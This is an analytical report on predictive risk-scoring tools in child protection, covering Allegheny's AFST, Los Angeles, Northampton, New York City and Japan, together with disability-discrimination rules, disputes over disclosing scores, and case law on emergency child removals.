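Because investigators never see the AFST score, Allegheny County concludes that it does not affect decisions to open a case or remove a child. But the score could still affect those decisions in other ways.

The investigator knows that hotline staff thought the referral worth pursuing. When the allegation itself is weak, an investigator might guess that the family's history or score led staff to pursue it, and might investigate more thoroughly as a result. If so, the county would open cases for a larger share of the families it investigates. The evidence on this is mixed. A 2023 draft of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the share rose after the AFST's launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a 20 percent fall in case openings for GPS referrals, but a similar fall for CPS referrals, where screeners did not use the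 score. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because better screening would also send investigators more families who needed help.

The software fault in the tool's early years provides a more useful test of whether the displayed score influenced the decision to open a case. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores in the middle of the range, the county opened cases far more often when the correct score was higher than the one displayed. Since the displayed scores were in the same range, the difference must have come from something else, most likely the family's records or what investigators found on their visits. The displayed score is therefore unlikely to have had a strong hidden influence, though it may have had a weak one.

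Investigators could also learn the score from written notes. Larimer County did not provide the score to investigators, but Grimon and Mills found that hotline teams there usually recorded it in their notes. The studies of Allegheny's hotline do not report whether referral notes mention the score or the high-risk label.

The score could also influence an investigation through staff who work on both sides of the screening decision. The county's assurance covers only the period after that decision, so it does not apply to a caseworker who makes a preliminary visit, or field screen, beforehand. A screener who later becomes an investigator would also know roughly what kind of family scores high. The research on the AFST does not measure either effect.

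Even if investigators never saw the score, their judgments would not be independent of it, because they can read many of the records the model uses. A parent's earlier case can raise the score at the hotline and separately worry the investigator.

The barrier matters because the AFST predicts removal. If a high score made an investigator more likely to recommend removing a child, nobody could tell afterward whether the model had predicted the removal or helped cause it.

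Child Welfare Monitor's *A potentially lifesaving algorithm in Allegheny County, PA* argues for giving investigators a similar tool, though it concedes that using one to decide on removals would cause an outcry. It proposes that no score should require a removal, but that agencies could require staff to open a case above a certain score, whether or not the child stays at home. It points out that many children have died after agencies failed to open a case despite a high score on an existing form. Those deaths are a reason to require some response to a high score, but they are weaker evidence for a new model, because the agencies already had a warning and did not act on it.

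### Where unequal removal rates arise

Investigators also contribute more than screeners to the racial gap in foster care, at least in Michigan. In a study of that state cited by Eiermann, Baron, Doyle and colleagues attribute 81 percent of the unwarranted racial disparity in placements to investigators' decisions and the other 19 percent to screening. An unwarranted disparity is a difference in placement rates between Black and White children who have the same potential for future maltreatment.

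If 20 of every 1,000 calls about White children ended in placement (an invented rate), the 55 percent difference found in Michigan would mean 31 placements per 1,000 calls about comparable Black children. Investigators' decisions would account for about 9 of the 11 additional placements, and screeners' decisions for about 2.

If other places resemble Michigan, a hotline tool that removed all unwarranted differences in screening would still leave about four fifths of the disparity in placements. This makes it harder to accept at face value Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate that the AFST closed 48 percent of Allegheny County's gap in removals. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Allegheny may differ from Michigan, the Allegheny gap includes differences in children's actual risk, and the estimate's margin of error includes much smaller effects. But the Michigan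 result suggests that the true effect is probably at the lower end of that range.

It also gives agencies a reason to consider tools for the investigation stage, where most of the disparity arises. A score could reduce unequal treatment there or add to it, and there is some evidence from agencies that have tried one.

### Scores that prompt a closer review

Eiermann counted 20 states where child protection agencies used predictive models between 2013 and 2020, including nine where agencies used them during investigations. The most common tool for investigations was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the probability of another maltreatment finding within 12 months and flags every child above 50 percent. The caseworker then usually reviews the evidence from home visits and can ask for more. A supervisor reviews the file independently and may consult the caseworker before they decide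 on a finding and a plan.

Eiermann studied 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states, all of which introduced such tools between 2016 and 2019. The study matched investigations from the year after each county's launch with investigations from the year before. Each pair shared the same county, child's race and sex, type of allegation, and history of confirmed maltreatment. All these counties used scores only after the screening decision, so the results should not reflect changes in hotline tools.

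Confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points. Agencies nationally confirm maltreatment in about one in five investigations, so this is a relative fall of about 4 percent. To test the result, Eiermann repeated the comparison without the two months on either side of the launch, and again with a false launch date one year earlier, when there should have been no effect.

| Change in confirmed maltreatment, in percentage points | Main estimate | Without the months around the launch | False launch date |
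|---|---|---|---|
| All children | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Black | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.3 |

The overall fall holds up in both checks, but the results by race are less certain. For Black children, the fall disappears when the months around the launch are left out. For Hispanic children, confirmations rose by 1.3 points around the false date, when nothing had changed, so the fall of 1.2 points around the real date could reflect ordinary year-to-year variation. The study is therefore only weak evidence that scores reduce racial disparities during investigations.

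Among the tenth of children with the highest predicted risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family receiving public assistance, so the extra findings fell disproportionately on poor families. Eiermann could not obtain the agencies' own scores and instead estimated each child's risk from age, sex and earlier findings. The changes in the ten equal risk groups average out to a slight rise, but the study reports a fall for all children together. Eiermann matched each group separately, so the figures need not agree exactly, but the difference in direction is a reason for caution about both.

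The tools are supposed to prevent further maltreatment, but there is no sign that they did. The probability of another confirmed finding within a year rose by 1.3 percentage points after the launch, but it rose by the same amount after the false launch date, so the tools probably did not cause the rise. Since late 2018, more jurisdictions have dropped such tools than adopted them, usually because of doubts about their effectiveness.

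Eiermann did not measure removals, because states report placements inconsistently and researchers cannot always tell which investigation led to a placement. A confirmed finding can lead to removal, but most do not.

Five of the 121 counties were large New York counties that used other tools. New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a model since 2018 to choose cases for extra review. It appears to be what Eiermann calls the Severe Harm Predictive Model, which estimates the likelihood of physical or sexual abuse within 18 months. Caseworkers and supervisors see its flags when they meet to decide on findings and plans. Confirmations fell by 1.6 points in the New York counties and by 0.5 points in counties with Rapid Safety Feedback.

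The news organization The Markup investigated the city's model in May 2025. According to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), The Markup found that the model uses 279 variables and that its developers trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighborhood, the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management", whether a parent was abused as a child, and past contact with the agency, even when the agency found nothing.

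Someone must have visited the family to record the state of the home, so the model probably relies in part on caseworkers' earlier judgments. The AFST instead uses administrative records and, in some versions, the type of allegation. Including caseworkers' observations may give a model better information about present conditions, but its score can also repeat an earlier caseworker's mistake or prejudice and make it look like new evidence.

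The city now uses six algorithms in child protection. The agency says they need no public oversight because they only set priorities for review and do not make final decisions. But its technical audit of the original model found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to real differences and partly to bias. Defector, whose article is strongly critical of the agency, also reports that the city's yearly disclosures do not explain in detail how caseworkers use the algorithms. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how often a review changes what happens to a family.

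### Supervisor alerts in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County has built its process around supervisors. Since August 2021 it has calculated a score from 1 to 10 for each referral that its hotline sends for investigation. A score of 10 covers the riskiest 10 percent (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). A referral with that score receives an "Enhanced Support" designation if the household includes a child aged 10 or younger, which calls for closer supervision of the investigation. Caseworkers cannot open the software, but they often learn of the designation from the supervisor's extra attention.

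The model uses LASSO with 292 features and predicts whether a child will enter foster care within 24 months. Among investigated children with scores in the top tenth, 56.9 percent entered foster care in that time, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Its AUC is 0.83, higher than the published figures for Allegheny and Colorado. The developers mistakenly describe this as classifying 83 percent of cases correctly, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks children.

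The county tested the alerts in three of its offices and compared the results with similar high-risk investigations elsewhere in the county. Deaths and near-deaths in the following months were 23 percent lower in the pilot offices. Staff there had more contacts with families and consulted more people who knew them. Later referrals also fell among children who stayed at home.

If the alerts caused that fall in deaths and near-deaths, this would be one of the most important results for any of these tools. But the county chose the pilot offices rather than assigning them at random, so differences in their staff, neighborhoods or management could explain some of the result. Deaths and near-deaths are also rare, and the developers give the percentage without the number of children it is based on. The county did the analysis with the Children's Data Network, a research center involved in developing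 such models.

The effect on removals is less clear. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* reports "no race-based increases in out-of-home placements" and no increase in racial disparities between August 2021 and December 2023. Safe and Stable Futures, a group that promotes predictive models, says foster care placements did not increase at all. The county's statement does not establish this, since placements could have risen equally for every racial group.

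Because of these results, the county made the tool permanent. It added three offices in June 2025 and 12 more between February and April 2026. The last of its 19 offices, West Los Angeles, joined in June 2026 and was due to start using the tool in late summer.

### Low scores that can end an investigation

The Los Angeles pilot also aimed to identify unnecessary investigations that fell disproportionately on Black families, according to Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022). Reviewers examined 40 referrals involving 81 Black children with low scores. None involved an allegation of physical or sexual abuse, and none led to a substantiated allegation or an open case. The reviewers still concluded that the hotline had been right to send these referrals for investigation, because many of the families needed services and follow-up. Many of the referrals involved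 domestic violence, and police were the most common source of the reports.

In July 2025 the county nevertheless began using low scores to select referrals that might not need a full investigation. The process, called Enhanced Referral Review, started in the Palmdale, Santa Clarita and Torrance offices. To qualify, a referral must have a score from 1 to 5 and a five-day response deadline. The rules also exclude more serious allegations and families with certain histories, such as those that include an adult whose parental rights a court has terminated.

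An email alerts the supervisor and a manager to each referral that qualifies. Staff read the caller's account, check other records and, in some offices, phone the caller. They then meet and decide by consensus whether to investigate, close the referral, or close it and connect the family with services. A manager must approve any closure. In the first five months, the software selected 378 of 2,005 investigations in the three offices, or 18.9 percent. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues do not report how many of these the offices closed. In May 2026, the county began three months of monitoring to track what staff decide and what happens to the children.

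All three offices reported that the software sometimes selected neglect referrals in which the caller had described something that clearly needed investigating. These families typically had low scores because they had few records, which shows why a low risk score cannot replace a safety assessment.

Wrongly closing a low-scoring referral is also harder to catch than a mistake in the county's high-score alerts because, as with a mistaken screen-out at the hotline, no investigation follows to correct it. Extra supervision of a family that did not need it takes staff time and subjects the parents to more scrutiny, but the investigation can still end without a removal. The meetings provide some protection because they give staff more time and information than the hotline had.

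The alerts arrive a day after the referral, by which time a caseworker may already have visited the family. Torrance gives caseworkers credit toward their workload for preparing a review that ends in closure, because they would otherwise go straight back into the rotation for new investigations. Supervisors check which referrals go forward so that the credit doesn't encourage careless closures.

### A rise in placements in Northampton County

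Northampton County, in eastern Pennsylvania, has produced the clearest evidence that a score can lead to more removals. In 2021 it commissioned a tool from the Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA) at Auckland University of Technology, whose researchers also led the work on the AFST. The county's hotline was handling about 8,000 calls a year, and county executive Lamont McClure expected the tool to help direct resources where they were most needed (CSDA, 2021). Safe and Stable Futures describes it as a tool for both hotline screening and quality assurance.

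Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested the effect of giving a predictive risk score to supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Their randomized evaluation covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, and supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, while little changed for those at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell. They found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

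This study provides stronger evidence about removals than the Los Angeles comparison because it used random assignment, while the Los Angeles offices may have differed for other reasons. Its result is also clearer than that of the Colorado hotline trial, which was too imprecise to show whether placements rose or fell.

The fall in later referrals suggests that some children became safer, but part of it may follow directly from the placements, because neighbors and teachers no longer have reason to report what happens in a home once the child has left. Services for the families who stayed together could also have reduced later referrals. If services caused most of the fall, the county might have achieved much of the benefit with fewer placements.

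Whether the additional placements were justified depends on how much danger the children were in, whether help at home could have protected them, and how they fared in foster care. A fall in referrals does not settle those questions. If the Northampton score predicts placement, as the AFST does, the additional placements would also make the model look more accurate, even if other children needed placement more.

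### Japan's score for the custody decision

Japan tried to give a score directly to the staff who decide whether to take a child from home. Its child guidance centers can take a child into temporary custody, in principle for up to two months. When the government began the project, a center could do this on its own authority. In fiscal 2022, centers handled 214,843 abuse consultations and took children into custody for abuse 29,860 times.

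Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) write in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* that the government spent about 1 billion yen on the tool from fiscal 2021. The developers trained it on about 5,000 abuse records. A worker would answer 91 questions on subjects such as injuries and the parents' attitude, and the software would return scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the likelihood of further abuse.

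In fiscal 2024, centers in ten local authorities tried the tool on 100 past cases, and senior staff judged the custody scores. They thought 41 were too low, 13 were too high, and eight gave a range too wide to be useful. Some serious cases that called for custody got extremely low scores. The Children and Families Agency, which was responsible for the project, postponed the release. It concluded that the tool was unlikely to be used by centers and might lead them to wrong decisions.

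Press reports in March 2025 described this as an error rate of about 60 percent, and Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, wrote that the tool had been incorrect in about that share of cases. The figure, 62 in 100, measures how often senior staff found fault with the score. The test did not establish whether the staff were right. The result was still a good reason to stop, because the tool would have had to persuade the same kind of staff, and they thought it underestimated the need for custody three times as often as it overestimated it.

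The tool's design explains many of the low scores. Workers could record that a child had an injury but not how severe or extensive it was, and the questions left out important signs such as weight loss. Adding questions would have made the tool too slow to use. The agency now hopes to build a model that reads case notes, and it has funded software to transcribe and summarize interviews and phone calls.

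Mie Prefecture has used a separate tool since 2020, and a case there shows how easily people can misunderstand a custody score. In February 2022 a nursery school reported possible abuse of a girl. Staff at the child guidance center decided against custody because her bruises were slight and her mother seemed willing to accept guidance. The next day they ran the software, which displayed a "protection rate" of 39 percent. The girl died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother. News reports implied that the center had left the girl at home because of the score.

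Staff had already made the decision, so the score could not have caused it. An official review found that staff had hardly used the software's analysis and recommended making better use of such tools. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that the software became a scapegoat and drew attention away from the people responsible. When the girl died, the score had not changed for more than a year because the center had been unable to meet the family again.

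The 39 percent meant that centers had taken custody in that share of past cases with similar answers, not that the girl had a 39 percent chance of being in danger. It was also not low compared with ordinary practice. Nationally, the number of custody decisions in fiscal 2022 was about 14 percent of the number of abuse consultations. A figure below 50 percent is therefore not necessarily a reason against custody.

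### What staff can do when they see the score

The tools differ in what the person who sees the score can do next and in how many decisions remain before a child can be removed from home.

| Tool | Who sees the score or flag | What they can do | What must still happen before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFST | Screener and hotline supervisor | Investigate or close the referral | An investigation, then a decision to seek custody |
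| Rapid Safety Feedback | Caseworker and supervisor | Review the evidence again | A decision to seek custody |
| New York City | Staff reviewing open cases | Examine the case more closely | A decision to seek custody |
| Los Angeles, high scores | Supervisor | Supervise the investigation more closely | A decision to seek custody |
| Los Angeles, low scores | Supervisor and manager | Close the referral early | A new referral and investigation |
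| Northampton | Supervisor | Choose cases for closer scrutiny | A decision to seek custody |
| Japan's national tool, as planned | Staff deciding on custody | Take the child or leave the child at home | Nothing |

When a score can only trigger a review, staff have a chance to discover that it is wrong. A supervisor in Los Angeles reviewing a high-scoring family may learn that the old concerns no longer apply. But the review also gives the agency more chances to find fault with the parents, especially in a poor household, where a caseworker may treat a lack of food or heating as neglect. More scrutiny can therefore lead to more removals even if nobody treats the score as a reason to remove a child. This is one possible explanation for the rise in Northampton.

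Staff may also use a score in ways its designers did not intend. Eiermann distinguishes several uses, including discovering an overlooked danger, prompting more checks in a borderline case, and justifying a decision staff have already made. The last would leave the decision unchanged but make it look better supported. This matters more near the end of an investigation, when a caseworker may already favor removal and a supervisor is deciding whether to agree. If both have seen the same high score, the supervisor's approval is a less independent check on the caseworker's judgment.

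## Rules on where a score may be used and who may see it

Supervisors in Los Angeles and Northampton County receive scores while an investigation is open, but Allegheny County has chosen to limit the AFST score to its intake office. Outside rules on such tools deal mostly with discrimination and public reporting, and do little to determine which staff may use a score or when.

### Allegheny's own restriction

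Only trained intake staff may see the AFST score. Ho and Burke reported in January 2023 that the investigating caseworker, the family and the family's lawyer are not allowed to know it. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, nobody outside the intake unit sees the score, which would rule out judges.

The limit matches a recommendation in the ethical review that the county commissioned. Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, worried that staff who knew a family's score might treat the parents as if they had already harmed their child. They advised the county to give scores only to suitably trained people who needed them to "further child protection goals". That test does not confine the score to the hotline. The county could train investigators too, and a supervisor deciding whether to seek custody of a child could plausibly claim to need the score.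 The review does not expressly ban such later uses.

Dare and Gambrill's reasons for approving the tool are narrower than their recommendation. They accepted that biased records might make the model's estimate of a Black family's risk too high, and compared this with policing, where software trained on past stops may send officers to stop more young Black men, and another stop does not correct the bias. They thought a hotline score was different because it leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out the family's actual risk, and because the agency intends any help that follows to support the family. Neither reason applies easily to a score that counts toward removal, because the home visit has already taken place by then and the parents are unlikely to see the loss of their child as support.

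In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed to limit access to the score to trained workers who directly needed it. It also agreed that screening was a suitable stage for the tool because an investigator would gather more information afterward. The reviewers had also called for protocols on using information about relatives who were not the main concern of a call. The department did not adopt these because it saw no problem of consent or privacy, partly because screeners could already open the same records. Investigators can open many of those records too, so the same argument could justify giving them the score.

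The department lists the limit on access among its design and policy choices and cites no law that requires it, so it could probably show investigators the score just by rewriting its own instructions. It has already revised other rules for the tool. Around 2023, the blog Child Welfare Monitor described a low-risk label for households that scored below 11 and had no child under 12. By April 2024, the label covered scores up to 12 and households with children as young as seven. If the blog's figures were right, the county had substantially widened the group of referrals that the software preselects for closing.

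Ho and Burke report in *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* that the county built another algorithm focused on newborns. Dare and Gambrill had considered it ethically important that the AFST scored families only after someone had called the hotline, instead of at every birth, because a call gives the county some grounds for examining a family's records without consent. *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families* (Veale, 2019), a review of a different county model, includes a section on function creep, the gradual spread of a tool to uses beyond its original purpose. With the newborn model, the county no longer confines predictive modeling to families whom someone has reported, although who sees the AFST score has not changed as a result.

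The restriction still constrains the county somewhat because it is a public commitment. Officials have repeatedly told reporters that the tool applies only at the start of a case. Critics would object if the county announced a change, but an unannounced one would be much harder to detect.

### Oregon's decision to stop

Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using its tool in June 2022. Allegheny's model had inspired the tool, but Oregon's version used the child's race to predict risk, which Allegheny's does not. Oregon's tool then applied a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial bias.

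Ho and Burke write that Oregon dropped the tool because of concerns about equity, two months after the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation into possible racial bias in such algorithms. Child Welfare Monitor, which supports the tools, says the AP was eager to take credit. It also accuses the AP of misrepresenting Cheng and colleagues' research by suggesting that the AFST had widened racial gaps in screening. In that research, the wide gap came from a hypothetical rule that followed the score alone. The criticism is fair about Allegheny, but it does not address Oregon's concern about its own model, which worked differently. It is unclear how much the news coverage influenced Oregon's decision.

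### Disability discrimination rules

Federal disability law is the closest thing to an outside limit on these tools. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule under Section 504 that took effect on July 8, 2024, and includes a section on child welfare (45 C.F.R. § 84.60).

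According to UConn (2025), this section prohibits decisions based on speculation, stereotypes or generalizations about disability, and requires agencies to evaluate parents on their parenting ability instead of on a measure of disability. Youth Law Center (2025) describes it as covering many decision points, starting when a family enters the system, so it appears to reach hotline screening. But it does not restrict the use of a score to the hotline or give a family the right to see one.

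It is less clear what the section requires of a statistical model. At various times the AFST has used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and receipt of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities. A parent could argue that a score based on what happened to other people with the same diagnosis is a generalization about disability. The county could answer that it relies on a measured pattern rather than a stereotype, and that a supervisor makes the decision. The county has said it counted the benefit partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect.

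Another part of the section, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that tools for assessing parenting ability be based on evidence or research and that a qualified professional carry out the assessment. Software that scores a household in one click would have trouble meeting the second requirement. The county's best reply would be that the AFST predicts a child's placement and does not assess parenting.

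Critics and defenders also disagree about whether disability belongs in such a model. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota expert on child welfare and disability, told Ho and Burke that these data describe traits people cannot change instead of behavior that social workers could address. Child Welfare Monitor responds that a factor can predict danger whether or not a parent can control it. That is true, but LaLiberte says that parents with disabilities are overrepresented in the child welfare system although there is no evidence that they harm their children more often. If she is right, disability could help predict which children will be removed from their homes even if it does not help predict which will be harmed.

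In *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a late 2023 ABA Journal article, Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids state and local governments from using screening tools that single out people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, replied that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of, computerized or manual, treated parental mental health and substance use as important. Her reply is hard to reconcile with the Colorado trial's model, which excludes disability.

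The part of the HHS rule that matters here has survived a lawsuit. Seventeen states sued in September 2024 to overturn the rule. Most later withdrew, and the rest narrowed their case to the "integration mandate", which requires states to serve people with disabilities in the community rather than in institutions where appropriate. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the law contains no such mandate, so the federal government now largely agrees with the states suing it, according to AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026).

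On September 1, 2026, five states and HHS asked the court to strike the integration provisions. Their *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) does not list the child welfare section, § 84.60, among the provisions to be struck. The states agreed to drop their remaining claims but kept the right to bring them again. *Texas v. Kennedy (formerly Texas v. Becerra)*, a case page by the disability rights group The Arc, now lists an order and final judgment. If the judge entered the proposed order, § 84.60 remains in force. The underlying ban on discrimination does not depend on the rule. The American Council of the Blind (ACB, 2026) noted that the requested ruling would change neither the ADA nor the Rehabilitation Act.

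### Federal scrutiny of the AFST

These laws can restrain an agency only if someone enforces them. In a finding against Arizona's child protection agency, the Justice Department (2024) concluded that concerns about a mother with a disability rested on stereotypes and speculation instead of on specific things she had done. A similar finding about the AFST would be harder to reach, because investigators would have to separate the effect of disability data from the effects of the other data in the score and of the supervisor's own judgment.

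The department began to examine the AFST. Citing three anonymous sources, Ho and Burke reported in January 2023 that its civil rights lawyers had asked people with concerns about the tool to file formal complaints, and that several had done so the previous fall. The county said then that it had not heard from the department. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, told the ABA Journal that a formal investigation opened in February 2023. She had filed or helped with complaints for three families, whose cases involved intellectual disability, mental health conditions and recovery from addiction.

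The department declined to comment, and the status of the investigation is unclear. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that opposes removals it considers needless and has followed the matter, wrote in April 2026 that it did not know whether the investigation was continuing and doubted that it was (NCCPR, 2026). The county was still describing the AFST on its website as in use.

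### New York's disclosure law and the EU's AI Act

New York City's Local Law 35 requires yearly public disclosure of the algorithms city agencies use. The report for 2025, issued in March 2026, covers the six algorithms of the city's child protection agency. But Defector found that these reports contain no detailed information about the data behind the algorithms. Disclosure also does not prevent the agency from using a score at a later stage.

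Disclosure has not reached the people most affected either. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes lawyers, advocates and parents who first heard of the city's main model from The Markup's reporters, about seven years after the agency began using it. Others knew that the model existed but not which factors it used. One mother in the article will probably never learn how the model scored her or whether her score was high enough to bring extra scrutiny.

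The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems on its list of high-risk uses, including risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. The list does not name child protection, and the closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. That entry might cover a score used to decide which families receive support, but it is a poor fit for a score used to choose families for investigation. Another entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but it would not cover a score that only hotline staff see. A European agency could therefore argue that a tool like the AFST is not high-risk, even though its errors can lead to an investigation of a family or leave a child in danger.

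### What the Hackneys could find out

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a Pittsburgh couple with intellectual disabilities, made the best-known attempt to learn an AFST score. In October 2021 they took their baby daughter to a hospital because she was refusing her bottle. She was dehydrated and malnourished. On November 10 a caller told the state hotline that both parents had intellectual disabilities and were struggling to feed the girl often enough, according to Ward (2024), in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*. A caseworker began investigating five days later, and the county took the child on November 18.

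The county told the AP that it routinely runs the AFST on neglect allegations, so it probably generated a score for the family. Officials would not disclose a score, and the county declined to discuss the case, citing its policy on legal matters.

The Hackneys may nevertheless have heard something about the result. Frank, who represented Andrew, told the ABA Journal that when the couple asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If the caseworker said this and meant the AFST, hotline information had reached someone who was not supposed to have it, perhaps through a colleague or a note in the file. The caseworker could also have been guessing or referring to another assessment. Frank's account is secondhand, so it cannot establish that the restriction failed, but it is a good reason for the county to check who has opened or passed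 on scores.

In January 2024 a family court judge allowed the county to seek a permanent home for the girl with her foster parents. The Hackneys sued the county and several of its staff on February 29. Local reports from around that time disagree about whether the girl's custody had been settled. Ward wrote that a hearing on permanent custody was due in May, while WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reported that the foster parents had already adopted her.

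By April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the lawsuit, which lets the case continue but does not decide whether the county discriminated. NCCPR expects the case to cover the algorithm as well as the staff's conduct. The algorithm may be a minor issue, because Ward and WPXI don't mention it when they describe the complaint. They report allegations of misleading testimony, suppressed evidence and withheld services. The lawsuit could still reveal the score, since each side in a civil case can demand relevant records from the other.

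The score may have made little difference, because a malnourished baby in a hospital would probably have prompted an investigation anyway. Staff also did not need the software to learn about the parents' disabilities. The caller had mentioned them, and so did the supervisor who applied for emergency custody. But without the score, the Hackneys cannot show whether disability records raised it, and the county cannot easily rule that out.

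### The arguments over disclosure

Allegheny County is not unusual in withholding scores. ACLU lawyer Anjana Samant told the ABA Journal that her organization knew of no agency that gave parents or their lawyers the score.

The argument for withholding the score is that it is not evidence of what a parent has done. Putnam-Hornstein calls it advisory, one of many things that staff consider. A judge told that a child had scored 20 might take the number as an expert finding of danger, although many children with that score never enter foster care. Dare and Gambrill's concern about stigma also supports withholding the score. Disclosure would also be hard to limit. If a parent's lawyer put the score in the court file, the agency's lawyer and the caseworker would see it too, and it would enter the removal decision, from which the county has tried to exclude it.

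Parents' lawyers answer that they cannot contest a score's influence on a case if they cannot see it. According to the AP, Frank knew what she was up against in court before the algorithm was in use. Secrecy also hides factual mistakes. If the county's software attaches another person's jail record to a father, he is the most likely to recognize the error, but he never sees it. Charity Chandler-Cole, who serves on Los Angeles County's Commission for Children and Families, raised a similar worry with Ho and Burke. Social workers had once come to her home over a false report, and a court had expunged a shoplifting offense from her teens. She wondered whether an algorithm would take account of either fact.

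General information about a model is not enough to work out a family's score. Richard Wexler, NCCPR's executive director, complains that agencies list the data they use but not how much each item counts. Allegheny releases the weights on request, but a lawyer who had them would still need the records of everyone in the household to calculate the score. A spokeswoman for Larimer County told Ho and Burke that the county did not have the variables and weights because they were part of the developers' code. The director of the Los Angeles agency could not explain how its tool worked.

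The argument about prejudice is strongest at a hearing on whether a child should go home, where the judge needs current evidence about the family and a prediction from old records adds little, but it is much weaker as a reason to deny a parent the chance to correct those records. An agency could show a parent's lawyer the client's records used in the calculation without revealing the score. The lawyer could then find a false match or an expunged offense, and the prediction would stay out of court. This disclosure would not help a parent who claims that the score itself led the county to investigate. To test that claim, the lawyer would need to know the score, whether it triggered a default, and what the supervisor wrote when deciding to investigate.

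## Removing a child before a judge has ruled

Parents in the United States normally have a right to a court hearing before the government takes their child. Officials may remove the child before a hearing only when they reasonably believe the child is in imminent danger.

The right comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving parents of the care of their children without due process of law, and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable seizures. Courts treat taking a child into custody as a seizure, so the child has a claim as well as the parents.

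A judge can also authorize a removal ex parte, meaning after hearing only from the agency. Officials can often get such an order within hours, so lawsuits over emergency removals tend to depend on whether the child could safely have waited that long.

### What counts as an emergency

New York's leading case began on a Thursday in January 1990, when a Brooklyn kindergarten teacher saw five-year-old Sarah Tenenbaum crying and asked who was hurting her. Sarah, who rarely spoke outside her home, nodded when the teacher named her father, and later pointed to the groin of a doll. The school reported this on Friday. Two caseworkers visited that evening, found a tidy home and no marks on Sarah, and left her there for the weekend without telling her parents about the suspected sexual abuse. On Tuesday, one of the caseworkers took Sarah from class to a hospital. Doctors found no evidence of abuse,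 and Sarah went home that night.

The caseworkers' supervisor knew that he could get a court order within a day, but nobody considered asking for one. He said it was standard procedure to remove children first and go to court later, and the city's lawyer confirmed that this was policy. In *Tenenbaum v. Williams* (1999), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that there is no emergency if officials have time to seek an order without endangering the child. The "mere 'possibility' of danger" is not enough, because that standard would justify taking a child whenever anyone suspected abuse. The court left it to a jury to decide whether there had been time in Sarah's case.

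Judge Jacobs of the Second Circuit dissented from this part of the ruling, writing that an emergency depends on the child's peril and not on "the case worker's schedule or the court's calendar". He had a point, since under the majority's rule the same danger can be an emergency on a Saturday night but not on a Tuesday morning. But the rule still allowed caseworkers to take Sarah at any moment if she needed protection sooner than a court could act.

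Pennsylvania falls under a different appeals court, the Third Circuit, which set its standard in *Croft v. Westmoreland County Children and Youth Services* (1997). An anonymous caller had reported that Henry Croft was sexually abusing his four-year-old daughter, and that she had recently left the house naked and told neighbors she slept with her parents. The report passed through several people before it reached the caseworker. The Crofts said the girl had once locked herself out while wearing a pajama top and gone to her nanny's house nearby, and that she often slept in their bed because she had seizures. The caseworker told Croft to move out that night or she would put his daughter in foster care, and he left.

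She later testified that after the interviews she did not know whether any abuse had occurred. She also said that county policy required a parent accused of sexual abuse to prove that it had not happened. The Third Circuit held that officials need "reasonable and articulable evidence" giving them good reason to suspect past abuse or an imminent danger of it. An anonymous tip can justify an investigation, but officials need corroborating evidence before they separate a family because of it.

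*Croft* is in one respect less demanding than *Tenenbaum*, because a reasonable suspicion of past abuse can be enough. But *Croft* was about whether the county had a good enough reason to separate the family at all, while *Tenenbaum* was about whether the city had to ask a judge first.

Courts on the West Coast require a more specific danger. In 1991 a psychiatric patient with severe delusions told her therapist that her brother-in-law would sacrifice his two-year-old son to Satan on the fall equinox. Police in Escondido, California, took the boy and his five-year-old sister from their home around midnight, wrongly believing that a court had ordered it. The parents got the children back two and a half months later.

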